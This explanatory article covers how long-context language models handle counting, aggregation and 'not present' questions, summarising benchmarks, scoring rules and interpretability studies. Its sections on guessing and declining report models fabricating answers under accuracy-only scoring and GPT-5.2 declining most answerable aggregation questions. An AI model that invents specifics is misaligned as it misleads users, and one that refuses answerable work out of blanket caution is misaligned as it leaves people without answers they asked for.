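# Long-context language model accuracy on counting, aggregation and "not present" questions

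## What the questions ask, and how answers are scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can take in very long documents and answer questions about them. A model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. Since 2023 researchers have tested whether the answers stay accurate as the text gets longer. In these tests, models find a single stated fact far more reliably than they count items, combine many items into a total, or correctly say that something is absent.

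Suppose a government agency proposes a rule and receives 2,000 comments from people and organisations. At 150 words each, the comments total 300,000 words, or about 400,000 tokens. An official gives them all to a model and asks what one particular hospital said, how many comments oppose the rule, and whether any comment mentions insurance.

The question about the hospital is a single-fact question because one passage answers it. The question about opposition is an aggregation question because its answer combines many passages, as would a share, a ranking or a trend. If somebody mentioned insurance, a single quotation answers the insurance question. If nobody did, it is an absence question, meaning that the correct answer is that the text does not contain the thing asked about, and no passage can be quoted to support it.

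### What it takes to prove a claim

Suppose 1,240 of the 2,000 comments oppose the rule. Some claims a model might make about the collection take far more reading to establish than others.

| Claim | Fewest comments that prove it | Fewest comments that refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some comment mentions insurance | 1 that does | all 2,000 |
| No comment mentions insurance | all 2,000 | 1 that does |
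| Every comment opposes the rule | all 2,000 | 1 that does not |
| Exactly 1,240 comments oppose the rule | all 2,000 | 1,241 that do, or 761 that do not |
| More than half oppose the rule | 1,001 that do | 1,000 that do not |

A model that skips one comment has still read 99.95% of them. But if the skipped comment opposes the rule, the model reports 1,239 opposed, which is one too few. If it is the only comment that mentions insurance, the model wrongly reports that no comment does. The claim that more than half oppose the rule would still be true. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of how models count sentences planted in a text, notes that if a model finds items one at a time and each step can fail independently, any rise in the failure rate per step has a larger effect the longer the count.

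An exact count can also be right by accident. A model that misses one opposing comment and wrongly includes a lukewarm one still reports the correct total of 1,240, so a correct total is weak evidence that it sorted the comments correctly.

It is hard to tell from a wrong total what went wrong. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026) presents RIKER, a test built on invented leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, with questions such as how many leases a given landlord has. To answer, a model must identify every relevant document, extract the right fact from each, and do the arithmetic. An error at any step makes the total wrong, so Roig reports aggregation separately from the measures of made-up answers. Some systems separate the steps by decomposition. They split the text into parts, ask a question about each part, and combine the answers, often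 with code.

### Three kinds of absence

Models make two opposite errors about absence. Fabrication is giving a specific answer about something the text does not contain. False absence is saying something is not in the text when it is. How hard these errors are to avoid depends on what is missing, and researchers have built tests around three cases.

In one kind of "not present" question, the entity is real but the detail is missing. For example, the official asks what the hospital expects the rule to cost, but the hospital's comment gave no figure. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, for which paid crowdworkers wrote more than 50,000 questions that a given paragraph could not answer. Each question had to be relevant to the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting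 right and gray whales, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is what the 1937 treaty was called. The paragraph never names the treaty, and the Act is the plausible wrong answer. When computer systems and people gave wrong answers to the unanswerable questions, about half of those answers exactly matched the plausible wrong one. RIKER includes a similar question about the pet deposit in a lease that has no pet clause.

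A question can also be about an entity that appears nowhere in the text, such as a hospital that never commented. Roig takes the names for these questions from the unused part of the pool that supplies names to the documents, so they look plausible but are certain to be absent. The only correct reply is "Unknown" or an equivalent, and any specific reply is certainly a fabrication. Invented names also help because a model asked about a real hospital could draw on its training and give an answer that is true but has no support in the comments.

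The official's insurance question is harder to settle than a question about a missing name. A computer can instantly search 2,000 comments for a name. But commenters can raise insurance without using the word, by complaining about premiums or deductibles, so a person or a program has to judge the meaning of every comment.

The remaining case is an omission that a reader can find by comparing two versions, such as when the agency posts the comments on Monday and reposts them on Friday with some missing. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. Their 4,302 test cases use poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software. In one, the original runs 117, 121, 125, 129 and the copy omits 121. The inputs are short, with the two versions together averaging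 about 5,000 tokens. The original also lists every item that could be missing, so a line-by-line comparison will find the gaps. An official with a single set of comments and a question about insurance has no such list.

### Exact match, partial credit and F1

Exact match gives full credit to an answer that equals the answer key and none to any other. If the key is 1,240, both 1,239 and 12 score zero. The rule suits names, dates and yes-or-no questions. RIKER applies it with some tolerance for formatting and compares lists as sets, so order doesn't matter. Roig can score this way without human judges because a program first fills a database and then uses templates to generate the documents from it, so the database contains the answer to every question.

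For counts, some researchers soften the rule. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *OOLONG*, a test of totals over large collections, score a numerical answer as

0.75^|true count − reported count|

An answer that is off by one earns 0.75, off by two 0.56, and off by ten 0.06. The score depends only on the absolute size of the miss. A model that reports 1,230 opposing comments when there are 1,240 is less than 1% off, yet it earns the same 0.06 as a model that reports 10 when there are 20. An answer about a large count can therefore score low even when it is accurate enough for the official to use happily.

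Scoring a list requires a different measure. Suppose 40 comments mention insurance, and a model lists 30 comments, 24 of which mention it. Recall is the share of relevant items that the model finds, here 24 out of 40, or 60%. Precision is the share of listed items that are relevant, here 24 out of 30, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here about 69%.

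Fu and colleagues explain why they did not use recall alone. A model could copy out the entire original document, and every missing line would be somewhere in its answer, for a recall of 100%. With a tenth of the lines removed, the precision of that answer would be about 10% and its F1 about 18%. (In SQuAD 2.0, F1 has a slightly different meaning, since it compares the words of an answer with the words of the key.)

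A score is hard to interpret without a baseline, the score of a method that involves no reading. For their baseline, Bertsch and colleagues guess at random when the answer is one of several options, and divide the items equally among the labels when it is a number. If the official's comments fall into three groups (for, against and neutral), a random guess would be right a third of the time about which group is largest, and the equal split would put 667 comments in each group. A model that scores 40% on the question about the largest group is therefore only slightly better than random guessing.

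A system that gives the same answer to every question can score better than chance. On the SQuAD 2.0 test set, a system that declines every question scores 48.9, because 4,332 of the 8,862 questions have no answer. The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried in 2018 scored 66.3, and people scored 89.5.

### Guessing and declining

Two models can get the same score while behaving very differently. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a clear example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with no document attached.

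| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it answers nearly every question and is wrong three times out of four. gpt-5-thinking-mini declines more questions and is right 46% of the time when it answers. The accuracy column does not show this difference, which matters to anyone planning to rely on the answers.

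Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a guess can only help under the usual scoring, which gives zero for both a wrong answer and no answer. The classic remedy is to subtract points for errors. With a penalty of L points for each wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L ÷ (1 + L): 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for a penalty of three. With a one-point penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated in the question so that a model can adjust its caution to it.

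Long texts produce the same split. On OOLONG's collections of short labelled texts, at about 256,000 tokens, Bertsch and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right. Its successor, GPT-5.2, attempted 32% and got 52.8% of those right. So GPT-5 answered about 37% of all the questions correctly, and GPT-5.2 about 17%. The newer model looks much worse at totals, mostly because it declined to answer so many questions.

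A model can also fail to answer because it runs out of output tokens. Many current models write reasoning tokens (intermediate text) before they answer, and an output budget limits how many they can write. A model that uses the whole budget labelling comments one by one never reaches the total and scores zero. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports the share of cut-off responses separately, which helps to distinguish a model that ran out of tokens from one that miscounted.

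Absence questions reverse the incentive by rewarding models that decline to answer. A scorer who accepts "Unknown" will often give credit both for "I cannot work this out" and for "the text does not contain this", although these are different claims. A model that declines out of general caution can therefore do very well on questions about hospitals that never commented, even with no sign that it searched for them. The test must also include answerable questions to reveal when this caution makes a model wrongly report information as absent.

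### From the needle test to RULER

The first widely used test of long-context accuracy used a single-fact question. In November 2023 the developer Gregory Kamradt released *Needle In A Haystack*, a program that places one statement in a long text, prompts a model to retrieve it, and repeats this with the statement at different depths and the text at different lengths. Tests of this design, with one or more hidden statements, are called needle tests. Kamradt's charts, *LLM Context Length Testing*, cover 15 depths and 15 lengths for GPT-4, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. At the longer lengths, GPT-4 began to miss statements placed 10% to 50% of the way through the text. Claude 2.1, which Kamradt tested up to 200,000 tokens, became less accurate as the text grew.

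Within months the plain test had become too easy to tell models apart. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, tested 17 models and found nearly perfect scores on it, so they wrote harder tasks. Some hide several numbers under one label, or under several labels, and require all of them. Others add decoys that closely resemble the item in the question. Two tasks approximate summarising by asking for the most common words in a long list, ten in one task and three in the other. Every model advertised a context window of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half still performed satisfactorily at that length. The score counted as satisfactory was 85.6%, the average that Llama 2 7B, a small older model, achieved on 4,000 tokens.

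RULER scores recall, so a model loses no points for adding wrong items to a correct list. Hsieh and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not check whether counting made-up words predicts performance on real documents, and they recommend more realistic tests where those exist. RULER's tasks remain in use because they separate abilities that a single score would combine. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results from 30 trials per length on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Retrieval from a fixed position stayed perfect up to 28,000 tokens, while accuracy at identifying the most common words fell to 90% at that length. Accuracy at following a value through six renamings had already fallen to about 30% by 16,000 tokens.

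## How well current models retrieve facts from long texts

Developers now publish scores on retrieval tests much harder than Kamradt's, including OpenAI's MRCR and GraphWalks. The best models of 2026 score close to full marks on MRCR and on one of the two GraphWalks tasks, with texts of up to about a million tokens. That is roughly eight times the longest text Kamradt gave GPT-4.

### One item among near-copies

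MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests whether a model can tell similar items apart. According to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, the model reads a long invented conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, and must then return the response to a specific one of those requests.

For example, a user might ask for a poem about rain, a riddle about rain, another poem about rain, a letter about snow, and a third poem about rain. The model must then return the second poem about rain. The riddle is a decoy with the right subject but the wrong form. The first and third poems are harder to rule out because they are also poems about rain, and only their position in the conversation makes them wrong. So the model has to find the poems and keep track of their order.

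Each repeated request counts as one needle. With eight needles, a model that picked a poem at random would be right an eighth of the time. OpenAI scores each answer by how closely its text matches the original, so a score of 96% is an average similarity, not the share of answers that were right.

| Model | Needles | Text length in tokens | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 128,000 | 95.2% |
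| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 4 | up to 256,000 | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 256,000 to 512,000 | 100.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

The GPT-5 score comes from LLM Stats, the GPT-5.2 score from The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, and the eight-needle scores from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost 18 points lower in the longer range than in the shorter one, while GPT-6 Astra scored fewer than four points lower. The official's 400,000 tokens of comments would fall in the range where GPT-6 Astra made no errors. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI may have beaten a long-standing challenge.

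OpenAI ran these tests itself and reports each model's best score across effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before answering. It also notes that ChatGPT may give slightly different answers from the versions it tested. Someone who pastes a long document into ChatGPT at an ordinary setting could therefore see lower accuracy.

### Following connections through a list

GraphWalks fills the context window with a list of one-way connections, called edges, between points called nodes. The name of each node is a meaningless string of digits and letters. With the names shortened to two characters, a tiny list might read:

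3f → a1, 3f → c7, a1 → 9e, c7 → 9e, c7 → 52, d0 → c7

One task asks for every parent of a node, meaning every node with an edge leading to it. For example, to answer that the parents of c7 are 3f and d0, a model has to find every edge that ends in c7.

The other task asks for every node at a set distance from a starting node. Nodes a1 and c7 are one step from 3f, and 9e and 52 are two steps from it. Mistakes spread further in this task. If a model overlooks the edge from 3f to c7 when it lists the parents of c7, it misses one item. If it overlooks the same edge at the start of a distance question, it also misses 52 and any other node that can be reached only through c7.

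Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives F1 scores for four models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners.

| F1 score | Distance, 256,000 tokens | Distance, 1 million | Parents, 256,000 tokens | Parents, 1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 99.96 | 97.5 |
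| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.7 | 74.3 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 |

All four models score lower on the longer texts, and lower on the distance task than on the parents task. The effect of length varies greatly by model. When the text grows from 256,000 tokens to a million, GPT-5.5's score on the parents task drops by about 32 points and Mythos 5's by about 2.5.

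OpenAI scored GPT-5.5, and Anthropic scored the Claude models after making two changes to the test. First, Anthropic gives full marks when a model correctly returns an empty list, as it should for the parents of d0 in the example above. The published F1 formula gives that answer zero. Second, Anthropic reworded the distance question to ask for nodes at exactly the set distance. A model that took the original wording to mean "up to two steps" would return a1, c7, 9e and 52. Only two of those are in the answer key, so the model would get an F1 of 67%. These changes may account for some of the gap between GPT-5.5 and the Claude models.

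Outsiders also cannot repeat the million-token tests through Anthropic's public service, because the problems are slightly too long for its limit.

### A complete list from a million tokens

The parents task is good evidence that models can succeed when an answer depends on the whole text. A list of a node's parents is complete only if no other edge in the text leads to that node, so every edge matters. In that respect the question resembles asking for every comment that mentions insurance. At 256,000 tokens, Mythos 5 nearly always gets the list right. Anthropic ran the set of problems five times. Four runs each missed one node, on the same problem, and the other missed none.

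The results at a million tokens are harder to interpret, because an average F1 of 97.5 does not show how many lists were complete. If a node has ten parents and a model finds nine, with no wrong ones, its F1 is 94.7. An average of about 97.5 could therefore mean that half the lists were one item short, or that one list in forty was entirely wrong and the rest were perfect. Counting the items in each list would give a wrong total half the time in the first case and very rarely in the second.

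Anthropic reports both the average F1 and the share of fully correct responses for a different test, DeepSearchQA, which has 900 questions that require exhaustive lists of answers from the web. Mythos 5, with search tools, had an average F1 of 94.2%, but only 87.0% of its responses were fully correct. Another 3.8% contained the correct answers plus some incorrect ones.

The parents task is also easier than the official's question because its items match literally. An ordinary text search could find every edge that ends in c7, but a model has to judge a comment about rising deductibles by its meaning. Mythos 5's score is strong evidence that it can cover a very long text without skipping much, but much weaker evidence of how well it judges meaning.

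### Gaps in the published scores

The newest models are hard to rank on retrieval because their developers report different tests. The GPT-6 Astra launch page has no GraphWalks scores, and the Claude and Gemini columns in its MRCR table are blank.

Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* reports that the model scored 95.2% on GraphWalks for texts of 256,000 to one million tokens. The article gives only this figure and doesn't say which task it covers. The score would be well above Mythos 5's at either length if it is for the distance task, but slightly below if it is for the parents task.

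Anthropic has changed which long-context tests it reports. The long-context sections of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, include only ProgramBench, and not GraphWalks or MRCR. In ProgramBench, a model receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, against 86.3% for Fable 5. Anthropic says it uses the test because the work can fill the whole million-token window and resembles what customers do in practice.

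That is a fair reason for a programmer to care about the score, but the official can learn little from it. The score does not measure how often a model overlooks a fact in a text it has read once, because a model can fail at ProgramBench by programming badly and can make up for a missed detail by running the program again.

The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for the company's newest general release, has no retrieval test either. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with results on professional, scientific and coding work. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* says that Argon seems to lead on long context but gives no number. For now, the scores of these models' predecessors are the better guide. The new models are unlikely to be much worse at retrieval, but GPT-6.2 Astra could still score differently from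 GPT-6 Astra.

### Independent tests from 2025

Researchers outside the large developers ran broader comparisons in 2025, on models that are now old. In July, Hong, Troynikov and Huber of the database company Chroma published *Context Rot*, which tested 18 models, including some from the GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 families. When the texts got longer but the tasks stayed equally difficult, the models became less reliable. This happened even on seemingly simple tasks, such as copying a sequence that repeats one word many times and has a single different word somewhere in it.

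Their needle tests are more relevant to the official. Accuracy fell faster with length when the hidden sentence was less similar to the question, and decoys reduced accuracy further. This suggests that a model is more likely to miss the comment about deductibles than a comment that says "insurance" outright, and the difference should grow with the size of the collection.

Hong and colleagues also tested models on questions about long chat histories. In one condition the models received the full history (about 113,000 tokens), and in the other only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). They did markedly better with the relevant parts alone. Chroma has a commercial interest in this result because it makes software that selects relevant passages for models to read, but it published the code so others can repeat the experiments.

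In September 2025, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models released HELM Long Context, a leaderboard that gives every model the same set of tasks. The tasks include question answering from RULER, questions about whole novels, and MRCR. This removes one problem with the scores developers publish themselves, since each developer chooses which tests and settings to report. The Stanford researchers concluded that models had made significant progress but still had considerable room to improve on some tasks.

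Developers have since replaced the models tested in both studies. The 2025 results are still useful for understanding what makes retrieval harder, such as decoys and indirect wording, but they are little help in estimating how much accuracy GPT-6 Astra or Mythos 5 loses at a given length.

### Judgement, totals and missing items

Neither MRCR nor GraphWalks tests whether a model can count items that it must first interpret. MRCR requires some counting, since the model has to identify which poem came second, but the count never goes above eight and the requests are identical. GraphWalks requires lists of exact matches. The official's question about opposition requires both judgement and a total. GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect on four-needle MRCR but scored poorly on OOLONG at a similar length, mostly because it declined to answer.

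The answers in MRCR are also short, so the test uses few output tokens. Notes on the official's 2,000 comments would take 200,000 tokens, at 100 tokens per comment. According to NDTV Profit, Gemini 4 Neon can output up to 64,000 tokens in a standard response and up to a million when it runs in the background. Google raised Gemini 4 Argon's output limit from 64,000 tokens to a million, according to Hindustan Times.

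These tests include almost no questions about missing items. MRCR always asks for a poem that is in the conversation, never for a ninth poem when there are only eight, so a model that would invent a ninth, or return the eighth and call it the ninth, can still score 100%. The closest equivalent in GraphWalks is a question about the parents of a node that has none, where the correct answer is an empty list. With Anthropic's correction, that answer is no longer penalized, but the F1 scores average these questions with all the others. Even a separate score for them would cover only exact strings.

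## Counting planted items

Researchers measure counting by planting a known number of items in a text and asking the model for the total, which GraphWalks and MRCR don't require. Because they choose both the number of items and the length of the text, they can tell whether errors come from having more to count or more to read.

### City scores hidden in essays

The most thorough experiment of this kind is *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, which Liang Twist Shan and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin-Madison released in September 2026. They took essays by the investor Paul Graham and inserted sentences such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86." Each inserted sentence is one record, and every record in a text names a different city. The model must count the records in the text, and only the exact total earns credit.

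Shan and colleagues used 1 to 20 records and texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, with 30 texts for each combination. They compared twelve pairs of models, each with one model that reasons and one that doesn't. Ten pairs are a single model with its reasoning switched on or off, and the other two are separate versions of a model. All are open models, which anyone can download, and have at most 32 billion parameters (learned numbers).

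Without reasoning, the models had to give the total straight away. Even in texts of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. So more than half of the models never counted 20 records correctly in 30 tries.

Reasoning helped every model, with gains of 28 to 63 percentage points when averaged over all the counts and lengths. The table gives five of the twelve pairs, including those with the largest and smallest gains.

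| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.5% | 98.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 54.8% | 98.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 29.2% | 79.4% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 50.1% | 78.1% |
| Nemotron Nano 3-4B | 28.4% | 59.8% |

Longer texts still made the reasoning models less accurate, especially when there were many records. For some of the weaker models, accuracy fell even with only five records. Gemma-4-E4B counted five records correctly every time at 1,000 tokens but only 43% of the time at 20,000. Two of the larger models were also tested at lengths up to 100,000 tokens. Over that wider range, Gemma-4-31B averaged 88% with reasoning and Qwen3-32B averaged 73%.

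Some of the errors at 100,000 tokens had little to do with counting. When a text of that length contained a single record, Qwen3-32B was right in 22 of 30 tries without reasoning and 14 of 30 with it. In 12 of the 16 failures with reasoning, the model reached its limit of 4,096 output tokens before giving a total, usually because it had started repeating the same phrases. The texts were also about three times as long as the model's original context window, and this run did not use YaRN, a method for extending the window. In a run with YaRN, average accuracy was higher with reasoning at every length.

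A single model's accuracy can also change erratically with text length. Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B counted 20 records correctly in none of 30 texts at 5,000 tokens, 21 of 30 at 8,000, and none of 30 at 15,000. Nobody knows why it did better at 8,000. A user who tested the model only at that length would badly overestimate its accuracy at the other two.

### How small errors add up

A model that counts by finding records one at a time has to succeed at every step. If the chance of failing at each step is g, and the failures are independent, the chance of getting through N steps without an error is

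(1 − g)^N

Shan and colleagues use this to approximate accuracy with reasoning. If g is 0.01, the model finds each record 99% of the time, but it counts 20 records correctly only 82% of the time and 100 records only 37%.

| Items to count | g = 0.001 | g = 0.01 | g = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 99.5% | 95% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 82% | 67% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 13% |
| 1,240 | 29% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

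The last row is the number of comments in the official's collection that oppose the rule. To have an even chance of reporting exactly 1,240, a model would have to fail at no more than about one step in 1,800.

The formula also explains why accuracy is lowest when a long text is combined with a large count. If a longer text doubles g from 0.01 to 0.02, accuracy falls by about 5 percentage points for 5 items, 15 points for 20 items and 23 points for 100 items.

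To test the formula, Shan and colleagues fitted it to the median accuracies with one count left out and predicted the accuracy for that count. The predictions were typically off by 3.6 points. That is a good fit, but they inferred g from the final answers rather than measuring the rate of missed records, so it includes anything that makes a total wrong, such as running out of output tokens. The formula also assumes that errors never cancel, although an omission and a double count can offset each other.

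It is much less useful for predicting accuracy at untested lengths. When Shan and colleagues fitted it to texts of up to 20,000 tokens and predicted the results for 25,000 to 100,000, even the best version was off by 18 points for Gemma-4-31B and 44 points for Qwen3-32B.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) had offered a similar explanation a year earlier in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They gave models paragraphs from Wikipedia and asked how often each word on a short list appeared. The table shows the results for paragraphs of 150 to 400 words. Each model had five attempts at every problem and got credit if at least one was correct.

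| Model | 1 word | 3 words | 6 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 50% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 55% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90% | 65% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 90% | 5% | 0% |

OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did very well here, but its accuracy fell below 40% when it had to count three or more words in texts of at least 2,000 words. Malek and colleagues suggest that small errors accumulate over many steps, that models miss words in long passages, and that they have trouble keeping several counts at once. The formula doesn't account for this last problem.

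Reasoning helped less consistently than in the newer experiment. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did far worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on lists of three and six words. All these models are now obsolete, so the scores are weak evidence of current accuracy.

### One look at everything, or one record at a time

To see why listing records helps, Shan and colleagues examined the internal workings of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, on texts of about 10,000 tokens.

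A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a state, a long list of numbers holding what the model has computed at that point. Components called attention heads bring in information from the states of earlier tokens.

Without reasoning, the two models count in roughly three stages:

1. As the model reads, the state at the end of each record picks up a rough indication of how many records have appeared so far.
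2. Just before the model gives its answer, certain attention heads draw on most of the records at once.
3. Later layers combine this information into one state, which determines the number the model writes.

The states in the first stage indicate each record's position only imprecisely. Shan and colleagues averaged the states for first records, second records and so on up to the tenth, then matched each state from new texts to the nearest average. If the states for different positions were clearly separate, nearly all the matches would be correct. In Qwen3-8B only 46% were, compared with 10% for random guessing.

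The combined state in the third stage also becomes harder to read as the count rises, because the averages for neighbouring totals move closer together. The ratio of the noise to the gap between these averages is about eight times as large for totals of eight to ten as for totals of one to three.

One simple theory is that the model estimates the number of records with an error that grows in proportion to that number. If the error is set so that accuracy is 30% for 10 records, the theory predicts about 80% for 3 records and 15% for 20. The measured medians at 1,000 tokens were 100% for 3 records and 0% for 20, so accuracy falls more steeply than the theory predicts.

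When the model reasons, it lists the records before giving a total. Certain attention heads focus on the next record in the text before the model writes each item. In one example from Qwen3-8B, about 90% of one head's attention to records went to the correct one. The states at the end of each list item are then much easier to tell apart, and the same matching test was correct 98% of the time.

The comparison of 46% with 98% exaggerates the difference. Shan and colleagues used only texts for which the model had written a complete, correct and numbered list, and the numbers in the list may have made the states easier to separate. In a broader sample that included incorrect answers and other list formats, the figures were 46% without reasoning and 59% with it for Qwen3-8B, and 40% and 72% for Gemma-4-E4B.

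### Switching heads off and swapping states

These measurements show that the states contain information about the count, but the models may not use it. Shan and colleagues therefore interfered with the models and observed the effect on their answers.

The first experiment used ablation, which means switching off selected attention heads. When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning, switching off the heads that attend to many records at once changed its total by an average of 55% of the true count. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed it by 4%. For Gemma-4-E4B, the figures were 25% and 6%.

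When the models used reasoning, switching off the attention heads that focus on the next record raised the rate of failing to list that record by 60 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 80 in Gemma-4-E4B. Switching off random heads raised it by 10 and 7 points. So the heads that focus on the next record help to find it, although the test used only ten lists per model.

The second method, patching, replaces a state in the model with one from elsewhere. Shan and colleagues used lists without numbers, so that the model could not read off its place. Suppose the model has just listed the fifth city. If the researchers replace its states at that point with those from the sixth, it should skip the sixth city and continue with the seventh. Qwen3-8B did this in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma-4-E4B in 21. When the researchers put back the model's own states, this happened in none of Qwen3-8B's trials and two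 of Gemma-4-E4B's.

The swapped states therefore control where the list continues, but it is less clear that they contain a counter. They also carry information about the sixth city itself, so the model might be locating "the record after Beijing" without tracking a number. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not distinguish between these explanations.

Another experiment showed that once a model had written its list, it counted the list rather than the original records. At that stage, the researchers erased the model's internal information about one or the other. Without the records, accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen3-8B and 70% for Gemma-4-E4B. Without the list, it fell to 1% and 15%, respectively. A record missing from the list therefore had little chance of being included in the total.

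A list is useful because a person can check it, and models can produce one without a special reasoning mode. Shan and colleagues switched reasoning off and told the models to list every record and then give the total. Qwen3-8B produced a complete list and the right total for 297 of 300 texts, and Gemma-4-E4B did so for 229. These texts had at most ten records and about 10,000 tokens.

Listing items before counting them also helps very small models. Shan and colleagues trained two from scratch to count chosen letters in 256 shuffled characters of Shakespeare. The model that learned to list the letters first reached 95% accuracy, while the one that answered directly levelled off at 21%. They trained each model only once, so the exact figures could vary.

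### Counting identical letters

In May 2026, Dai and Fan of Stanford proposed a more pessimistic explanation of why models miscount in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*. They gave models strings such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many times the letter appeared. Models were accurate up to a certain length, then suddenly gave round numbers that were often far from the correct count. Dai and Fan concluded that a model has a limited number of internal states for counting, like a person counting on their fingers, and guesses when it runs out.

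*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) revises this work and extends it to 205 models. It defines a model's counting capacity as the length up to which the model gives the exact count more often than not. The median capacity is 50 letters and the highest is 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. Capacity is 352 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 317 for Claude Fable 5 and 96 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With commas and spaces, 317 letters take up about 950 characters, a tiny fraction of Fable 5's million-token window.

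Newer models are only slightly better. The median was 35 for models released in 2023 and 56 for those released in 2026, while the median context window grew about 80-fold. Claude Opus 5 reaches 179 without reasoning and 132 with it, far below the older Opus 4. Repeated tests of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, which is much too little to explain the gap between them.

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in capacity was zero, even though reasoning typically used 224 times as many output tokens. This appears to contradict the large gains that Shan and colleagues found.

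This is probably because each city has a name, so a model that has written "Seoul, 86" can look for that record in the text and continue from there. When the items are identical letters, a model that has written "40 so far" can't find the fortieth "a" because it looks the same as the thirty-ninth. Copying out the string with a number attached to each letter would solve the problem, but the two models that Dai and Fan asked to copy such a string began to make mistakes after a few hundred letters.

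Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They described a series of swaps between named objects and asked models where each object ended up. In 12 of 13 cases, reasoning increased the number of swaps that models could follow, by a median factor of 4.6. So reasoning helps when a model can write down its progress and find its place again.

Errors also build up differently in the two kinds of counting. Under Shan and colleagues' formula, a model that counts 40 items correctly 80% of the time would fall to 20% at about 290 items. With identical letters, accuracy typically drops from 80% to 20% over a range only a tenth of the model's capacity. Independent, equally likely errors would not produce such a sudden drop, so Dai and Fan's idea of a limited capacity fits the letter results better.

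The comparison with fingers is harder to defend. When Gemini 3.7 Flash passed its limit, 32 of its 47 errors were exactly 100 too low, with the last two digits correct. A model that had run out of states and was guessing should get every digit wrong about equally often. Changing the comma to a section sign (§) also cut Claude Sonnet 5's capacity from 89 to 19, a larger drop than we should see if the model had a fixed stock of states for counting anything.

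### Whether the right count is there but never reported

Two other studies from May 2026 suggest that models often compute the right count and then fail to report it. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) asked models to count items such as cats in short passages that also mentioned similar animals. Garcia trained a probe, a simple program that estimates the count from a model's internal states. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's rounded estimate was correct 98.7% of the time, while the model's own answer was correct 7.2% of the time.

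A small amount of extra training on the model's attention heads raised accuracy from 7.2% to 83.1%. Retraining only the part of the output that produces digits did not help when the model wrote its answers freely, which suggests that the information is lost before it reaches the output. The starting accuracy depends heavily on the set-up. Without the extra training, the same model scored between 0.1% and 38.8% with other prompts and output limits.

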